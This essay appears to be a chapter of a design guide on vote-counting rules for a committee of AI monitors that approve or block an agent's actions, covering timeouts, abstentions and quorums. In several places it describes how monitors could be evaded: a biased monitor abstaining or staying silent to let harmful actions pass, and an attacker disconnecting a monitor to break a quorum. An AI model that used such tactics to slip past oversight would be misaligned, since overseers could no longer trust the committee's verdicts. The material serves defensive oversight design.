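Kubernetes' *Dynamic Admission Control* documentation for version 1.35 describes what the server does when a webhook gives no usable answer. The server waits 10 seconds by default, and operators can set any limit from 1 to 30 seconds. After a timeout or an unrecognised error, it applies the webhook's failure policy, which either rejects the request ("Fail", the default) or lets it continue ("Ignore"). Since one rejection is enough to stop a request, the default is a one-flag rule in which a missing answer counts as a flag.

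Some software built on Kubernetes changes that default. KEDA, a Kubernetes add-on, uses Ignore as its default in version 2.13, according to its *Admission Webhooks* documentation, so that other work can continue when its webhook is down. Operators who want every request checked have to change the setting.

Failing closed can also prevent recovery. iximiuz Labs' *Lesson in Kubelings* describes an outage at Jetstack, a Kubernetes specialist. An automatic repair restarted the machines that ran a webhook, and the webhook became unreachable. Its policy was Fail and it covered a broad range of requests, so the server rejected almost every change, including those needed to restart the webhook. A committee of monitors could cause the same deadlock if an agent needs its approval to repair the monitors' servers.

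Kubernetes' *Admission Webhook Good Practices* advises operators not to let a webhook control the part of the cluster where it runs. For mutating webhooks, it recommends failing open and using a separate validating check on the final result, so that if the first check fails, the second can still block a bad request. A gateway that leaves unresponsive monitors out of the vote has no second check unless the designer adds one.

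Kubernetes (2022) also describes a middle course, in which critical controls fail closed and less critical ones may fail open.

The server counts rejections caused by webhook errors separately from those where the webhook refused the request. A gateway that logs missing votes separately from verdicts can make the same distinction among blocked actions. An operator who sees a hundred of them can then tell whether the agent has become dangerous or a provider is down.

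### When a channel fails in a trip system

Industrial plants use trip systems to shut down equipment when sensors detect danger. In a two-out-of-three system, three channels monitor the same hazard, and the equipment shuts down if two of them signal danger. If one channel fails or is out for repair, the operator can set it to "trip", so that it always counts as signaling danger, or bypass it, so that it never does.

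The choice changes the rule for the two channels that still work. The table uses the monitors' error rates to show by how much.

| State of the third channel | What it takes to shut down | Dangers missed | False shutdowns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working | 2 of 3 channels | 10.4% | 0.73% |
| Failed, set to trip | 1 of the other 2 | 4.0% | 9.8% |
| Bypassed | both of the other 2 | 36% | 0.25% |

After a second failure, the equipment shuts down at once if both failed channels are set to trip, but it cannot shut down if both are bypassed.

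The seven-monitor committee is in the same position when a provider outage leaves only the checker and the human able to vote, and the gateway drops the other five. If a tie blocks the action, either monitor can block it alone, as in the second row, and the committee misses 4% of harmful actions during the outage. If a tie lets the action run, both must object to block it, as in the third row, and the committee misses 36%.

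Engineers design a trip system's shutdown to leave the plant in a safe state, but blocking an agent's next step may not be safe if the agent is halfway through moving data between systems or restoring a backup. For such tasks, the gateway should require approval of the whole sequence before the first step, or fall back on a tested way of undoing the steps already taken.

### What each default costs in practice

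The rate of false blocks per action understates how much work stops, because agents take many steps. If monitors fail to answer 10% of the time and silence counts as a vote to block, a harmless action has a 1.1% chance of being stopped. An agent that needs approval for 50 harmless actions in a row then has a 42% chance of at least one false block. That chance falls to 7% if the gateway leaves silent monitors out of the count and treats ties as blocks, and to 1% if every monitor answers.

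If silence counts as a block, the share of harmless actions stopped depends heavily on how often monitors fail to answer. At the 3.3% rate from *AgentJudgeBench*, that share is 0.13%, so making the monitors more reliable may help more than changing how silence is counted.

Hossain and colleagues tested their single monitor by running two small language-model agents on office tasks, with and without a gate that blocked both violations and unknowns. The first agent completed 104 of 120 harmless runs without the gate and 100 with it, and the second completed 110 and 106. The gate reduced the number of malicious runs in which the agent did something unauthorised from 52 to 6 of 120 for the first agent, and from 58 to 7 for the second. Failing closed stopped few harmless runs from being completed because the monitor rarely returned "unknown".

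When the researchers gave the monitor only part of the record of events, blocking unknowns cut completed harmless runs to 76.7%, compared with 83.3% for the first agent with the complete record. The monitor also recognised fewer of the violations that build up over several steps, 51 of 80 test cases instead of 69. But the number of malicious runs with an unauthorised effect rose only from 6 to 8 of 120. Blocking unknowns probably prevented some unauthorised effects, although the researchers did not report results with unknowns allowed through.

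The researchers suggest sending unknowns to a person along with a statement of what evidence is missing. That would save some harmless work, but the person will also make mistakes. In the same paper, 80 volunteers judged proposed actions, half of which were malicious. Those who saw only a short description approved 55.0% of the malicious actions. Those who saw a summary of the action's combined effect, linked to the supporting events, approved 24.2%. Real reviewers would see far fewer malicious actions and might pay less attention.

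Frequent false blocks also push teams to bypass the committee. A team whose agent stalls several times a day may switch the default to fail-open, shorten the list of actions that need a vote, or give the agent a credential that avoids the gateway. Any of these could cause more unsafe approvals than a less strict default would have. An emergency exemption is safer if the designer plans it in advance. The Kubernetes documentation has a "breakglass" example that lets users with a special permission skip one webhook. For a gateway, only a person should hold that permission, and the log should record each use.

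The harm from fail-open defaults is harder to notice, because work continues normally when a warning is lost. *Why LLM Agents Collapse Without Oversight* (Wang, 2026) reports that attacks kept succeeding where software could not parse an auditor's flags, even though a readable flag would have stopped the agent.

### A default for each cause and level of reversibility

The right default for a missing answer depends on whether its cause is likely to be related to harm, and on how bad it would be to approve an unsafe action. The table gives starting points for the seven-monitor committee. A designer should revise them after measuring how often each cause occurs on harmful and harmless actions.

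| Cause of silence | Action is easy to undo | Costly to undo | Impossible to undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timeout, or silence with no known cause | drop | block | block |
| Confirmed outage or bad credential | drop | drop | block |
| Refusal by a model | drop | block | block |
| Unreadable output | drop | block | block |
| Human reviewer does not reply | drop | drop | block |
| *If the total is a tie* | *run* | *block* | *block* |

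To apply the table, the gateway adds the same weights as in the sample rule, except that a dropped monitor has a weight of 0. The database deletion can't be undone, so its total is 3 − 2 − 2 = −1 and the gateway blocks it.

The middle column depends most on the cause. A confirmed outage is usually unrelated to the action, and counting five missing answers as blocks would stop all work until the provider recovered. Human reviewers often don't answer because of the time of day. A timeout may mean that the monitor found something worth investigating, a refusal may mean that the action contains attack code, and unreadable output may contain a flag. These links to harm are plausible but mostly unmeasured. A committee that reviews legitimate security work may see many refusals on harmless actions. An outage that an attacker could cause should also count as a block.

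Dropping missing votes requires a minimum turnout, because otherwise one approval could let a high-stakes action run while the other six monitors are down. In the first column, if every monitor is down, the total is zero and the action runs. That is acceptable for editing a draft with a full version history, provided the gateway alerts someone. No cell counts silence as an approval, because a designer who wants fewer false blocks can instead drop the missing vote or raise the number of flags needed to block an action.

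The gateway should use its own records, not the agent's description, to decide whether an action can be undone. The agent in the database case believed it was deleting an old copy and might have described the deletion as reversible. If the gateway cannot confirm that a backup exists, it should use the last column.

Reversibility also depends on what comes next. In an example from Hossain and colleagues, an agent copies raw invoice data into a report, which is easy to undo, and then emails the report to an outside auditor who was supposed to receive only totals. The email can't be undone, and to a monitor that sees only that step, it looks like an ordinary message to an approved recipient. A lenient default for the copying is reasonable only if the monitors vote separately on the sending and the record they receive for that vote includes the copying.

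## Deciding when a monitor may abstain

A designer can choose whether monitors may answer "cannot assess", but cannot stop them from timing out. Without that answer, a monitor that has no basis for a judgment must guess, and the gateway counts the guess like any other vote.

Suppose three of the seven monitors have good evidence about an action and are each right 90% of the time, while the other four can only guess at random. The monitors' errors are independent, harmful and harmless actions are equally common, and the gateway decides by a simple majority of the votes cast. The majority is right 85.9% of the time if all seven must vote, and 97.2% of the time if the four guessers abstain.

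### The swing voter's curse

*The Swing Voter's Curse* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1996) showed that a poorly informed voter can do better by abstaining, even when voting takes no effort or money. A vote changes the result only when the other votes are tied or nearly tied, so the voter should consider how likely it is to be right in those cases rather than in general. If better-informed voters share its aims, its vote may only cancel one of theirs.

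Morton and Tyran (2008), in *Let the Experts Decide*, analyse a group of three. Suppose one monitor is right 90% of the time, the other two are each right 65% of the time, both states are equally likely, and a coin toss settles ties.

1. If both weaker monitors abstain, the strong one decides alone and the group is right 90% of the time.
2. If one weaker monitor now votes, it changes nothing when it agrees with the strong one. When they disagree, it creates a tie.
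3. They disagree in 38% of cases, and the strong monitor is right in 83% of those.
4. In those cases, voting replaces an 83% chance of the right result with a 50% chance. The group's overall accuracy drops from 90% to 77.5%, so the weaker monitor should abstain.

The answer changes if the other weaker monitor is already voting. The third vote then breaks ties, and a monitor that is right 65% of the time breaks them better than a coin toss. With all three voting, the group is right 83.2% of the time. No monitor can improve on either arrangement by changing only its own choice, so the group could settle on the worse one.

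The better arrangement depends on how much more accurate the strong monitor is than the others. If the strong monitor is right 83% of the time and the others 79%, all three together are right 89.9% of the time, more often than the strong monitor alone.

A designer who knows these accuracies can get the same benefit from the optimal weights described earlier, without any abstentions. Allowing abstention improves on those weights only when a monitor has information the designer lacks about the monitor's reliability on a particular action. The rule-based checker, for example, can detect whether any of its rules cover the command.

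The argument also holds only if abstentions don't affect the count. Under the sample rule, "cannot assess" has a weight of −1, so the four guessers in the opening example would block every action by abstaining. If the rule instead required a majority of the monitors that don't abstain, the three informed monitors would decide, and a timeout would still count as a vote to block.

### How people abstain in experiments

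Battaglini, Morton and Palfrey (2005), in *The Swing Voter's Curse in the Laboratory*, tested the theory on 56 Princeton students in groups of seven. Each group had to identify which of two jars the experimenters had chosen by rolling a die. Each student privately drew one of eight balls. Six were white, and the other two were red for one jar and yellow for the other. A coloured ball identified the jar with certainty, and a white one gave no information about it. Every member earned 80 cents if the majority was right and 5 cents if it was wrong, whether or not they had voted.

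Students with a coloured ball always voted for the right jar. When the two jars were equally likely, those with a white ball abstained 91% of the time, close to the 100% the theory predicts. *Information Aggregation and Strategic Abstention in Large Laboratory Elections* (2008) reports very similar results in groups three times the size.

Abstention was less common when the die favoured one jar by five to four. The theory still predicts that everyone with a white ball abstains, but only 73% did, and 20% voted for the more likely jar. If a monitor has information that most actions are harmless, it may similarly approve an action about which it has no other evidence. If the designer has already used the rate of harmful actions to set the threshold, such approvals cause that rate to be counted twice.

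In Morton and Tyran's experiment, no voter had perfect information, but everyone knew who was better informed. When the better-informed voter was 90% accurate and the others were 65% accurate, groups largely left the decision to the better-informed voter, which was the best arrangement. When the accuracies were 83% and 79%, many of the less-informed voters still abstained, although the group would have done better if everyone had voted.

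Morton and Tyran also tested groups in which two voters were each right 83% of the time and the third 79%. If the weakest member of such a group abstains, the other two tie whenever they disagree, and the group is right 83% of the time. If all three vote, it is right 91.2% of the time. A monitor told to "leave it to the experts" could therefore withhold the vote that would have broken a tie between them.

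### When universal voting is better

In the opening example, the four weaker monitors had no information. If they were instead right more than about 73% of the time, the committee would do better when they vote, even though the other three are right 90% of the time. Several moderately accurate votes can contain more information than a few very accurate ones.

Mooers, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *Liquid Democracy or Direct Democracy*, prove a more general result. In their model, everyone knows who the experts are and how accurate they are. Each other voter privately learns its own accuracy, which lies between 50% and the experts' level. For some group sizes and distributions of accuracy, majority voting by everyone is strictly better than every equilibrium in which anyone might abstain. (An equilibrium is a set of strategies that no voter can improve on alone. The theorem covers equilibria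 in which voters of the same type use the same strategy.)

Even where abstention helps, the benefit can be small. The table gives the probability of a correct decision when experts are right 70% of the time and the other voters' accuracies are spread evenly between 50% and 70%.

| Group | Everyone votes | Non-experts below about 58% abstain | All non-experts abstain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 voters, 1 expert | 71.7% | 72.4% | 70.0% |
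| 15 voters, 3 experts | 83.2% | 84.9% | 78.4% |

The ideal amount of abstention adds 0.7 or 1.7 percentage points, while too much subtracts 1.7 or 4.8. A designer who permits abstention therefore relies on the monitors to abstain in the right cases.

In the first of two experiments, participants saw the accuracy of their own information as a number before each vote, and they abstained about as often as the best equilibrium requires. Mooers and colleagues then used the recorded choices to simulate many repetitions of the experiment. On decisions where universal voting and voting with abstention gave different results, universal voting was more accurate in only 44% of the simulations with groups of five and 31% with groups of fifteen.

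In the second experiment, participants watched moving dots for one second and judged whether some of them were drifting left or right. Nobody told them how accurate they or the experts were on this task. Universal voting was now more accurate in 58% of the simulations with groups of five and 69% with groups of fifteen, though the two rules were about equal in a group of 125. More accurate participants were not significantly less likely to abstain. Participants also overestimated the experts, believing them to be right about 71% of the time in the smaller groups, when the actual figure was 63%.

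A monitor's situation is probably closer to the second experiment, because it has no reliable figure for its accuracy on an unfamiliar action. Before permitting abstention, a designer can require every monitor to answer on each test action and also report whether it would have abstained. If a monitor's answers are about as accurate when it would have abstained as when it would not, allowing abstention will only discard votes.

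Mooers and colleagues also studied delegation, where a voter hands its vote to an expert instead of abstaining. In theory, some equilibrium with delegation always beats universal voting. But in the first experiment, participants delegated two to three and a half times as often as they should have, which gave the experts too much weight. A gateway that lets monitors pass their votes to a stronger monitor would risk giving that monitor too much weight as well.

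### Incentives to abstain

The case for abstention assumes that a voter wants only the right decision. A human reviewer may also want to avoid blame. Suppose the reviewer gains one point of reputation for a correct verdict, loses four for a wrong one, and neither gains nor loses by abstaining. Voting then raises the reviewer's expected reputation only if the reviewer is more than 80% sure. In general, if an error loses c times as much reputation as a correct verdict gains, the reviewer needs a confidence above c/(1 + c). A reviewer who is 75% sure would abstain, although four votes of that quality would improve the committee in the opening example.

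The experiments do not measure this effect. Participants received the group's payoff whether or not they voted, so abstaining could not protect them from a loss. Mooers and colleagues mention a possible pressure to vote, since people may regard abstaining as cowardly.

A monitor may also abstain to serve aims of its own. For example, it may favor approval because its provider sells the agent it is judging, or because its training left it with a preference for letting agents finish their tasks. If it approves a harmful action, the log records a wrong verdict. Where abstentions have a weight of zero, it can abstain instead, which removes a possible vote to block without being logged as an error. Where an abstention counts as a block, a monitor that aims to obstruct harmless work can also do so without a logged error. The next section covers the related problem of monitors staying away to defeat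 a minimum turnout.

A designer can weaken these incentives by evaluating abstentions as well as verdicts. The evaluation should compare a monitor's abstention rate with that of similar monitors on the same labelled actions, and its rate on harmful actions with its rate on harmless ones. If the monitor abstains more often on harmful actions, the gateway can give its abstentions a positive weight towards blocking, calculated in the same way as a timeout's weight. Abstaining would then no longer help the monitor get harmful actions through.

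A monitor that shares the committee's aims can also vote strategically. In other rounds of Battaglini and colleagues' experiment, a computer cast extra votes for the first jar, whichever jar was correct. As the theory predicts, students with a white ball sometimes voted for the second jar to cancel those votes. When the jars were equally likely to be correct, they did so 43% of the time with two computer votes and 77% with four. The predicted rates were 36% and 76%.

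A monitor that knew another monitor approved everything might vote to block, without any evidence of harm, to offset that monitor's vote. This could help the committee in the short run, but the monitor's votes would no longer reflect its own judgement, and weights estimated from them would be wrong. The designer would do better to remove or reweight the biased monitor and instruct the others to judge only the action.

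### Whether language-model judges abstain when they should

The models that Rao and Callison-Burch tested never chose "cannot assess" on yes-or-no items, which would be right if every item had a clear answer. In *Cherry-pick Override*, Xu (2026) tested judges on cases where the correct verdict, according to the dataset, was non-committal.

The judges received factual claims with evidence collected by human annotators, and could answer "supports", "refutes", "conflicting" or "not enough evidence". Of the 285 claims, 150 were labelled "conflicting", 35 were labelled "not enough evidence", and the other 100 had a clear answer. The prompt strongly encouraged "conflicting". It listed four situations that called for that answer, included an instruction not to reduce a mixed case to "refutes", and gave three worked examples.

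A panel of three older models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini), deciding by majority vote, still took a side on 28 of the 150 claims with conflicting evidence (18.7%) and on 6 of the 35 with too little evidence. One claim was that face masks cause hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen. The evidence refuted this for healthy people but included a caveat about prolonged N-95 use by people with lung disease. The panel answered "refutes" with an average confidence of 0.96.

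Four newer models, each judging alone, took a side on conflicting evidence more often than the panel did. The last column gives the results with a neutral prompt that only named and briefly explained the four verdicts.

| Judge | Took a side, original prompt | Took a side, neutral prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 4 | 21.3% | 59.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.3% | 63.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 30.0% | 64.4% |
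| gpt-oss-120b | 48.0% | 63.1% |

The instructions therefore had a large effect. For GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, nearly all of the improvement came from a proper definition of "conflicting" and the instruction not to reduce mixed cases to "refutes". Removing the list of situations and the worked examples had little effect on these two models but made the other two considerably worse. The paper is inconsistent about whether the longer prompt also produced more false "conflicting" verdicts on clear claims, so a designer who copies this approach should measure how often they occur.

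Voting added a further problem, because the majority rule sometimes discarded a non-committal verdict. Complete ballots exist for 27 of the panel's 28 errors on conflicting claims. In 14 of them, all three judges took the same side. In the other 13, two judges outvoted a third that had declined to take a side.

Xu also tried a rule under which a single "conflicting" verdict prevents the panel from taking a side. Errors on conflicting claims fell from 28 to 15, but the panel's accuracy on clear claims fell from 78% to 67%.

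Some judges could identify a conflict that their verdicts had ignored. In a fresh conversation, Xu asked each judge only whether the evidence contained material support both for and against the claim, with a quotation for each side. GPT-5.6 Terra answered yes on 29 of the 44 conflicting claims where it had taken a side, and Claude Sonnet 5 on 28 of 45. On clear claims that they had judged correctly, they answered yes only 7.5% and 11.6% of the time, respectively. The other two models failed the checks that Xu had set in advance to test whether the question measured recognition.

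A gateway could ask a monitor about the evidence before asking for a verdict, but this can also cause errors. When GPT-5.6 Terra first listed the evidence on each side, it took a side on 17 fewer conflicting claims but wrongly called 11 more clear claims conflicting. Claude Sonnet 5 and gpt-oss-120b improved with a smaller increase in such errors or no measurable increase, and Mistral Small 4 did not improve.

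Scoring may explain part of this reluctance. Xu cites an argument by Kalai and colleagues (2025) that models learn to guess because admitting uncertainty lowers an accuracy score as much as a wrong answer does. Xu's experiment does not test that explanation. Its results also depend on the dataset's labels, and two reviewers who independently labelled 20 of the claims agreed on only 10. "Conflicting" is also a finding about the evidence, while "cannot assess" describes the monitor's own position. The results are a reason to test whether monitors abstain when they should, but do not predict how often monitors will fail to do so.

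### When the whole committee declines to decide

An abstention is one monitor's ballot, and the committee may still reach a decision from the other ballots. A committee could also decline to decide when no monitor has abstained, for instance if four approve and three block. The voting rules so far do not allow this, because under them a motion either passes or fails.

In Xu's study, a separate program lets the panel's one-sided verdict through only if the judges' average confidence is high enough, and otherwise returns "no commit". A cut-off of 0.90 reduced errors on conflicting claims from 28 to 16, but it also reduced the share of clear claims the panel decided correctly from 78% to 65%. Confidence did not separate correct verdicts from errors very well. It averaged 0.90 on the panel's 28 errors and 0.93 on its correct verdicts on clear claims.

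*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) gives a mathematical guarantee for committees of models that generate answers. The designer has k models and chooses a number s. The algorithm draws a candidate answer from the models and compares the probabilities they assign to it. It tends to reject an answer that only a few of the models would give, and it returns nothing after a fixed number of failed attempts.

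On each attempt, the chance of an unsafe answer is no higher than the average chance for the safest s models, even if nobody knows which ones they are. Suppose s is three and the safest three of five models give an unsafe answer 0.2% of the time on average. With up to ten attempts, the chance of an unsafe answer is at most 2%, however unsafe the other two models are.

The guarantee depends on the algorithm being allowed to return nothing. If the safe models rarely give the same answers, it will often return nothing. The algorithm offers no protection if all the models are unsafe, and the risk can accumulate over repeated use. It also requires the probabilities of whole answers, so a gateway cannot apply it directly to seven votes.

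A gateway can still use a third outcome, holding an action for review when it has neither enough approvals to run nor enough votes to block. With seven monitors, it might run an action on five approvals, block it on four votes to block, and hold it otherwise. The database deletion, with three approvals and two blocks, would have gone to review. A held action does not run until it is reviewed, so holding is safe only where waiting is safe. If nobody ever reviews the held actions, holding them has the same effect as blocking them.

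### Choosing an answer format

Requiring every monitor to answer suits a committee whose monitors all have relevant evidence and are reasonably accurate on every kind of action they see. It also prevents monitors from abstaining to avoid blame. It does not suit the rule-based checker, which has no basis for either answer when no rule matches.

For most committees, it is better to start by letting monitors abstain with a stated reason, because the right response depends on the reason. The table lists suggested responses for the seven-monitor committee when an action is hard or impossible to undo.

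| Reason for abstaining | What the gateway does |
|---|---|
| The monitor should not judge this case | Gives it a weight of 0 and counts the remaining votes |
| The action is outside what the monitor can judge | Gives it a weight of 0 and records the gap in coverage |
| Named evidence is missing | Holds the action while someone obtains the evidence |
| The evidence points both ways | Holds the action for review, even if a majority approves |
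| No reason, or one not on the list | Counts it as a vote to block |

The gateway should check these reasons before accepting them. For example, it can confirm from its own records that a monitor helped write the code or that no rule covers the command. A voting rule that assigns zero weights also needs a minimum number of actual verdicts, for the same reason as one that drops votes.

Holding an action whenever a monitor reports conflicting evidence would prevent the kind of two-to-one error that Xu found, but it could overload the reviewers. If each of seven monitors independently reports a conflict on 2% of harmless actions, about 13% of them will go to review. The designer can apply this rule only to serious actions or require two such reports.

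A confidence score lets a monitor abstain by degrees, since a score of 50% has almost no effect when the gateway adds log-odds. Confidence scores work poorly if monitors are confident about the wrong cases, as Xu's judges often were. A single number also cannot distinguish missing evidence from conflicting evidence, so the gateway should collect the reason for a monitor's uncertainty separately.

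In the database case, monitors 4 and 5 ran out of time while searching the company's code. If the answer format had let them report an unfinished search before the deadline, they would have abstained and named the missing evidence instead of timing out. Under the table above, the gateway would then have held the deletion until the search was complete.

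## Checking that no monitor gains by staying silent

Suppose the gateway in the database case uses a motion to run, decides by simple majority, and treats the vote as valid only if at least five of the seven monitors take part. Three monitors approve, monitors 3 and 7 vote to block, and two time out. Five have taken part, so the vote is valid, and the gateway deletes the database by three votes to two. If monitor 3 had also timed out, only four would have taken part, the motion would have failed, and the database would have survived. Monitor 3 was right to oppose the deletion, but its vote to block brought turnout to the five needed for the deletion to go ahead.

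This is a no-show paradox, in which a voter gets a better result by staying away than by voting sincerely. A rule satisfies the participation criterion if the paradox can never occur. The criterion matters even if no monitor would stay silent on purpose, because under a rule that fails it, an honest vote to block can cause an unsafe approval, as it did here.

### A test for two outcomes

Suppose there are only two outcomes and the other six ballots are fixed. Voting leaves a monitor worse off only if its preferred outcome wins when its vote is missing but loses when it votes for that outcome. So a rule satisfies the criterion exactly when changing a missing vote into a vote for an outcome never defeats that outcome.

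The four-ballot model of Laruelle and Valenciano already covers most of this test. Its conditions ensure that a supporter of the motion never does better by abstaining or staying away than by voting yes, and that an opponent never does better by abstaining than by voting no. The only case left open is whether an opponent might do better by staying away, so the designer has to check that changing an absence into a no vote never makes a failing motion pass. A program can check this with only 84 comparisons, one for each set of totals the other six monitors can produce.

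A rule that adds up weights passes this check when every kind of missing vote has a weight between those of an approval and a block. The four majorities all meet this condition, but weights estimated from data may not. In the earlier example of silence as evidence, a monitor that ran out of time on a long investigation added 2.4 towards blocking. A weak monitor that flags 30% of harmful actions and 10% of harmless ones adds only about 1.1 when it flags an action. If its long silences had a weight of 2.4, it could do more to block an action by running out of time than by voting to block. The designer can prevent this by capping the weight of a monitor's silence at the weight of its flag, but the rule then ignores some of the evidence.

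### How a participation quorum fails the test

A participation quorum is a minimum number of monitors that must take part for the vote to be valid. An approval quorum is a minimum number of votes in favour of the motion. The table compares the two for a motion to block that is decided by simple majority.

| Votes cast | Participation quorum of five | Approval quorum of three |
|---|---|---|
| 4 block, 1 approves, 2 silent | Met. The motion passes and the gateway blocks the action. | Met. The gateway blocks the action. |
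| 4 block, 3 silent | Not met. The motion fails and the action runs. | Met. The gateway blocks the action. |

Under the participation quorum, the monitor that wants the action to run loses four to one if it votes, but wins if it stays away. Under the approval quorum, it gains nothing by staying away. An attacker can also get the action to run under the participation quorum by disconnecting any one of the five active monitors, including the one that approves of the action.

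This participation quorum fails in four of the test's 84 comparisons. In each failure, exactly four of the other monitors have taken part and the motion leads by at least two votes. The failures are few, but they occur when turnout is low, which is when the quorum is meant to protect decisions.

A monitor can gain by staying silent even if it doesn't know how the others voted. Suppose one of seven monitors is trying to let harmful actions run. Each of the other six is silent 10% of the time and flags 80% of harmful actions when it responds. The table shows the share of harmful actions that run.

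| Condition added to the simple majority | It votes to approve | It stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| At least five monitors take part | 17.9% | 18.7% |
| At least three vote to block | 17.2% | 9.9% |

Under the participation quorum, the monitor's vote to approve backfires in 8.1% of cases, because it completes the quorum for a motion to block that then passes. It helps in 7.3%, by turning a three-to-two vote to block into a tie, so the monitor does slightly better by staying silent. If the others are silent only 3.3% of the time, approving backfires in 1.2% of cases and helps in 3.4%, so voting is better. The incentive to stay silent grows when other monitors are failing, and a monitor on the same provider may be able to detect that.

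He and Yu's system in effect has a participation quorum of 100%, so a monitor without a veto can block a change by not answering when objecting would fail to stop it.

Counting only actual verdicts towards the quorum makes things worse. Laruelle and Valenciano describe a quorum of this kind in the US Congress, where members could sit in the chamber and defeat a bill by not voting, until Speaker Thomas Reed changed the rule in 1890 to count everyone present. Similarly, if a gateway requires five verdicts, a monitor can break the quorum by answering "cannot assess". Rules that drop missing votes do need some minimum, for the reasons given in the last two sections, but requiring a minimum number of votes in favour of the motion avoids this problem.

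### Why an approval quorum passes

An opponent's vote does not count towards an approval quorum, and it makes a majority harder to reach. Opponents therefore cannot defeat a motion by staying away, alone or as a group, if it would have passed with them voting against it.

Laruelle and Valenciano combined four kinds of quorum with their four majorities. Besides the participation and approval quorums, they considered one that counts yes votes and abstentions together and one that defeats a motion if too many members vote no. Among these combinations, an opponent has a reason to stay away only when a participation quorum is added to a simple majority or a majority of those present. Many parliaments use one of these two combinations. The Belgian rule described earlier is the first, and the German Bundestag uses the second. Turkey's parliament adds an approval quorum of a quarter of its members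 to a participation quorum of a third, but opponents still have a reason to stay away.

An absolute majority is an approval quorum of more than half the committee, so the sample rule passes the test. A lower approval quorum also passes, but it may be too low to be safe. If the motion is to run the action, and the rule is a simple majority with an approval quorum of three, the gateway would still delete the database by three votes to two. The counting condition for safety also applies here, so if three monitors rely on the same faulty inventory, the quorum should be at least four.

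Under an approval quorum, a monitor that opposes a motion gains nothing by staying silent instead of voting no, but the motion can still fail because supporters don't vote. If an action is hard to undo, the quorum should therefore apply to the motion to run it, as with the majorities.

### What referendums show

Referendums offer the most evidence on quorums, because voters face a yes-or-no question and can stay at home. Côrte-Real and Pereira (2002), in *The voter who wasn't there*, traced the no-show paradox in two-option votes to the turnout conditions that many countries attach to referendums. These conditions are meant to make the result representative, but the paper's main result is that no voting rule can guarantee this when people may abstain, unless one assumes something about what the abstainers want. In the database case, for example, if three monitors approve and two block, the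 full committee could be five to two for running the command or four to three against, and no rule based only on the five votes cast can match both. Côrte-Real and Pereira therefore recommend first deciding how to interpret an abstention and then deriving the rule from that.

Italy requires half the electorate to vote for a popular referendum to be valid. *Approval quorums dominate participation quorums* (Maniquet and Morelli, 2013) reports that every such referendum from 1996 until 2011 failed because too few people voted. In 2005, Italians voted on loosening restrictions on stem-cell research and fertility treatment. The Vatican and Catholic bishops encouraged people to abstain, and only about a quarter of the electorate voted. About 88% of those who voted favoured ending the limits on research, but the limits stayed. We can't tell from the result alone how many people abstained as a tactic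 and how many did not care.

Theory predicts that voters who oppose a change may stay at home to defeat it when there is a participation quorum. *Referendum design, quorum rules and turnout* (Aguiar-Conraria and Magalhães, 2014) used a model of individual voters to show that such a quorum changes opponents' incentives. An opponent's vote can complete the quorum and let the change pass, or it can tip the majority against the change. Maniquet and Morelli prove that the first event is more likely than the second in a large electorate of uncertain size, even when the voter expects turnout to reach the quorum. The calculation for seven monitors compares the same two events, and its result depended on how often the other monitors were silent.

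The tactic can also backfire. Suppose four monitors want to block an action, three want to run it, and the vote on a motion to run it needs a turnout of three. If all four opponents stay silent to break the quorum, the three supporters still meet it, and the action runs against the majority's wishes. Maniquet and Morelli show that a participation quorum can produce this error as well as the more familiar one, in which a change fails although most people want it. An approval quorum avoids both errors in their model, because voting sincerely is then the only rational choice. It is even better than a participation quorum at ensuring that a change passes only if enough people have a clear preference either way, which is the purpose of a participation quorum.

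Their model assumes that voting takes no effort, and the advantage of approval quorums shrinks without that assumption. Vorobyev, Valei and Matveenko (2023), in *Approval vs. Participation Quorums*, assumed that voting takes the same effort for every voter. They found at most two kinds of stable outcome apart from trivial ones. In one, supporters of the status quo do not vote. Every vote cast is then for the change, so the two quorums give identical results. In the other, some supporters of the status quo do vote. The two quorums can then give different results, but only if voting takes little effort and the two sides are moderately unequal, and the difference is small.

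Models in which parties mobilise their supporters support the same conclusion. In an early version of their paper, Herrera and Mattozzi found that the two quorums always lead to the same outcomes. The published version, *Quorum and Turnout in Referenda* (Herrera and Mattozzi, 2010), describes a "quorum paradox", in which expected turnout would exceed the quorum only if there were no quorum. Avoiding this requires a quorum of less than half the target turnout, so a country that wants 60% of people to vote should require less than 30%.

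According to Vorobyev and colleagues' summary, evidence from actual votes and experiments supports the prediction that participation quorums lower turnout. The few studies of approval quorums suggest a smaller reduction, and possibly none.

The model without voting costs fits most monitors better. The gateway pays for a language model's answer, and the language model saves nothing by withholding it. Voting does take effort for a human reviewer, who may skip a vote that seems unlikely to matter under either quorum. Vorobyev and colleagues conclude that the best choice is often an approval quorum close to half the number of voters, or no quorum at all. For seven monitors, such an approval quorum is close to the sample rule's four approvals.

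### The case for counting who took part

People usually defend participation quorums by arguing that low turnout makes a result less legitimate. A small group that gains from a change has had time to organise, while others may not yet know that the change would harm them. Vorobyev and colleagues cite an earlier study by Matveenko, Valei and Vorobyev, which found that having no quorum is never best for voters as a whole. According to Herrera and Mattozzi, a participation quorum does not always favour the status quo, since it can also discourage the status quo's defenders from campaigning.

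A similar argument applies to a committee of monitors. With an approval quorum of three, an action can run on three approvals while four monitors stay silent, and any of those four might have found a problem. Requiring five answers gives at least two more monitors a chance to object. The no-show paradox may also seem unlikely if the monitors are separate programs that cannot see one another's votes and have no reason to withhold their own.

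*Optimal Dynamic Majority-Quorum Rules* (Bhatt, Gehrlein and Valkanova, 2026) models this concern mathematically. A planner wants to do what the majority of a fixed group prefers. Votes arrive at random times before a deadline, and each day the planner either acts on the votes so far or accepts a penalty for waiting. At the start, every possible number of supporters is equally likely. The best policy is to act once one side's lead is large enough, given how many people have voted and how much time remains. The model yields a quorum, which is the turnout at which the votes received give enough information about the people who have not voted.

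The paper's formula gives these results for a committee of seven.

| Approvals | Blocks | Still to answer | Chance that a majority of all seven would approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 4 | 98.6% |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 92.9% |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 78.6% |

A gateway that tolerates a 2% chance of contradicting the full committee could run an action after three approvals and no blocks, but should wait in the other two cases. As the deadline approaches, waiting gains less, and the lead required to act falls to zero. At the deadline, the planner follows whichever side is ahead, however few have voted. In this theory, low turnout can justify waiting for more votes but never rejecting the motion.

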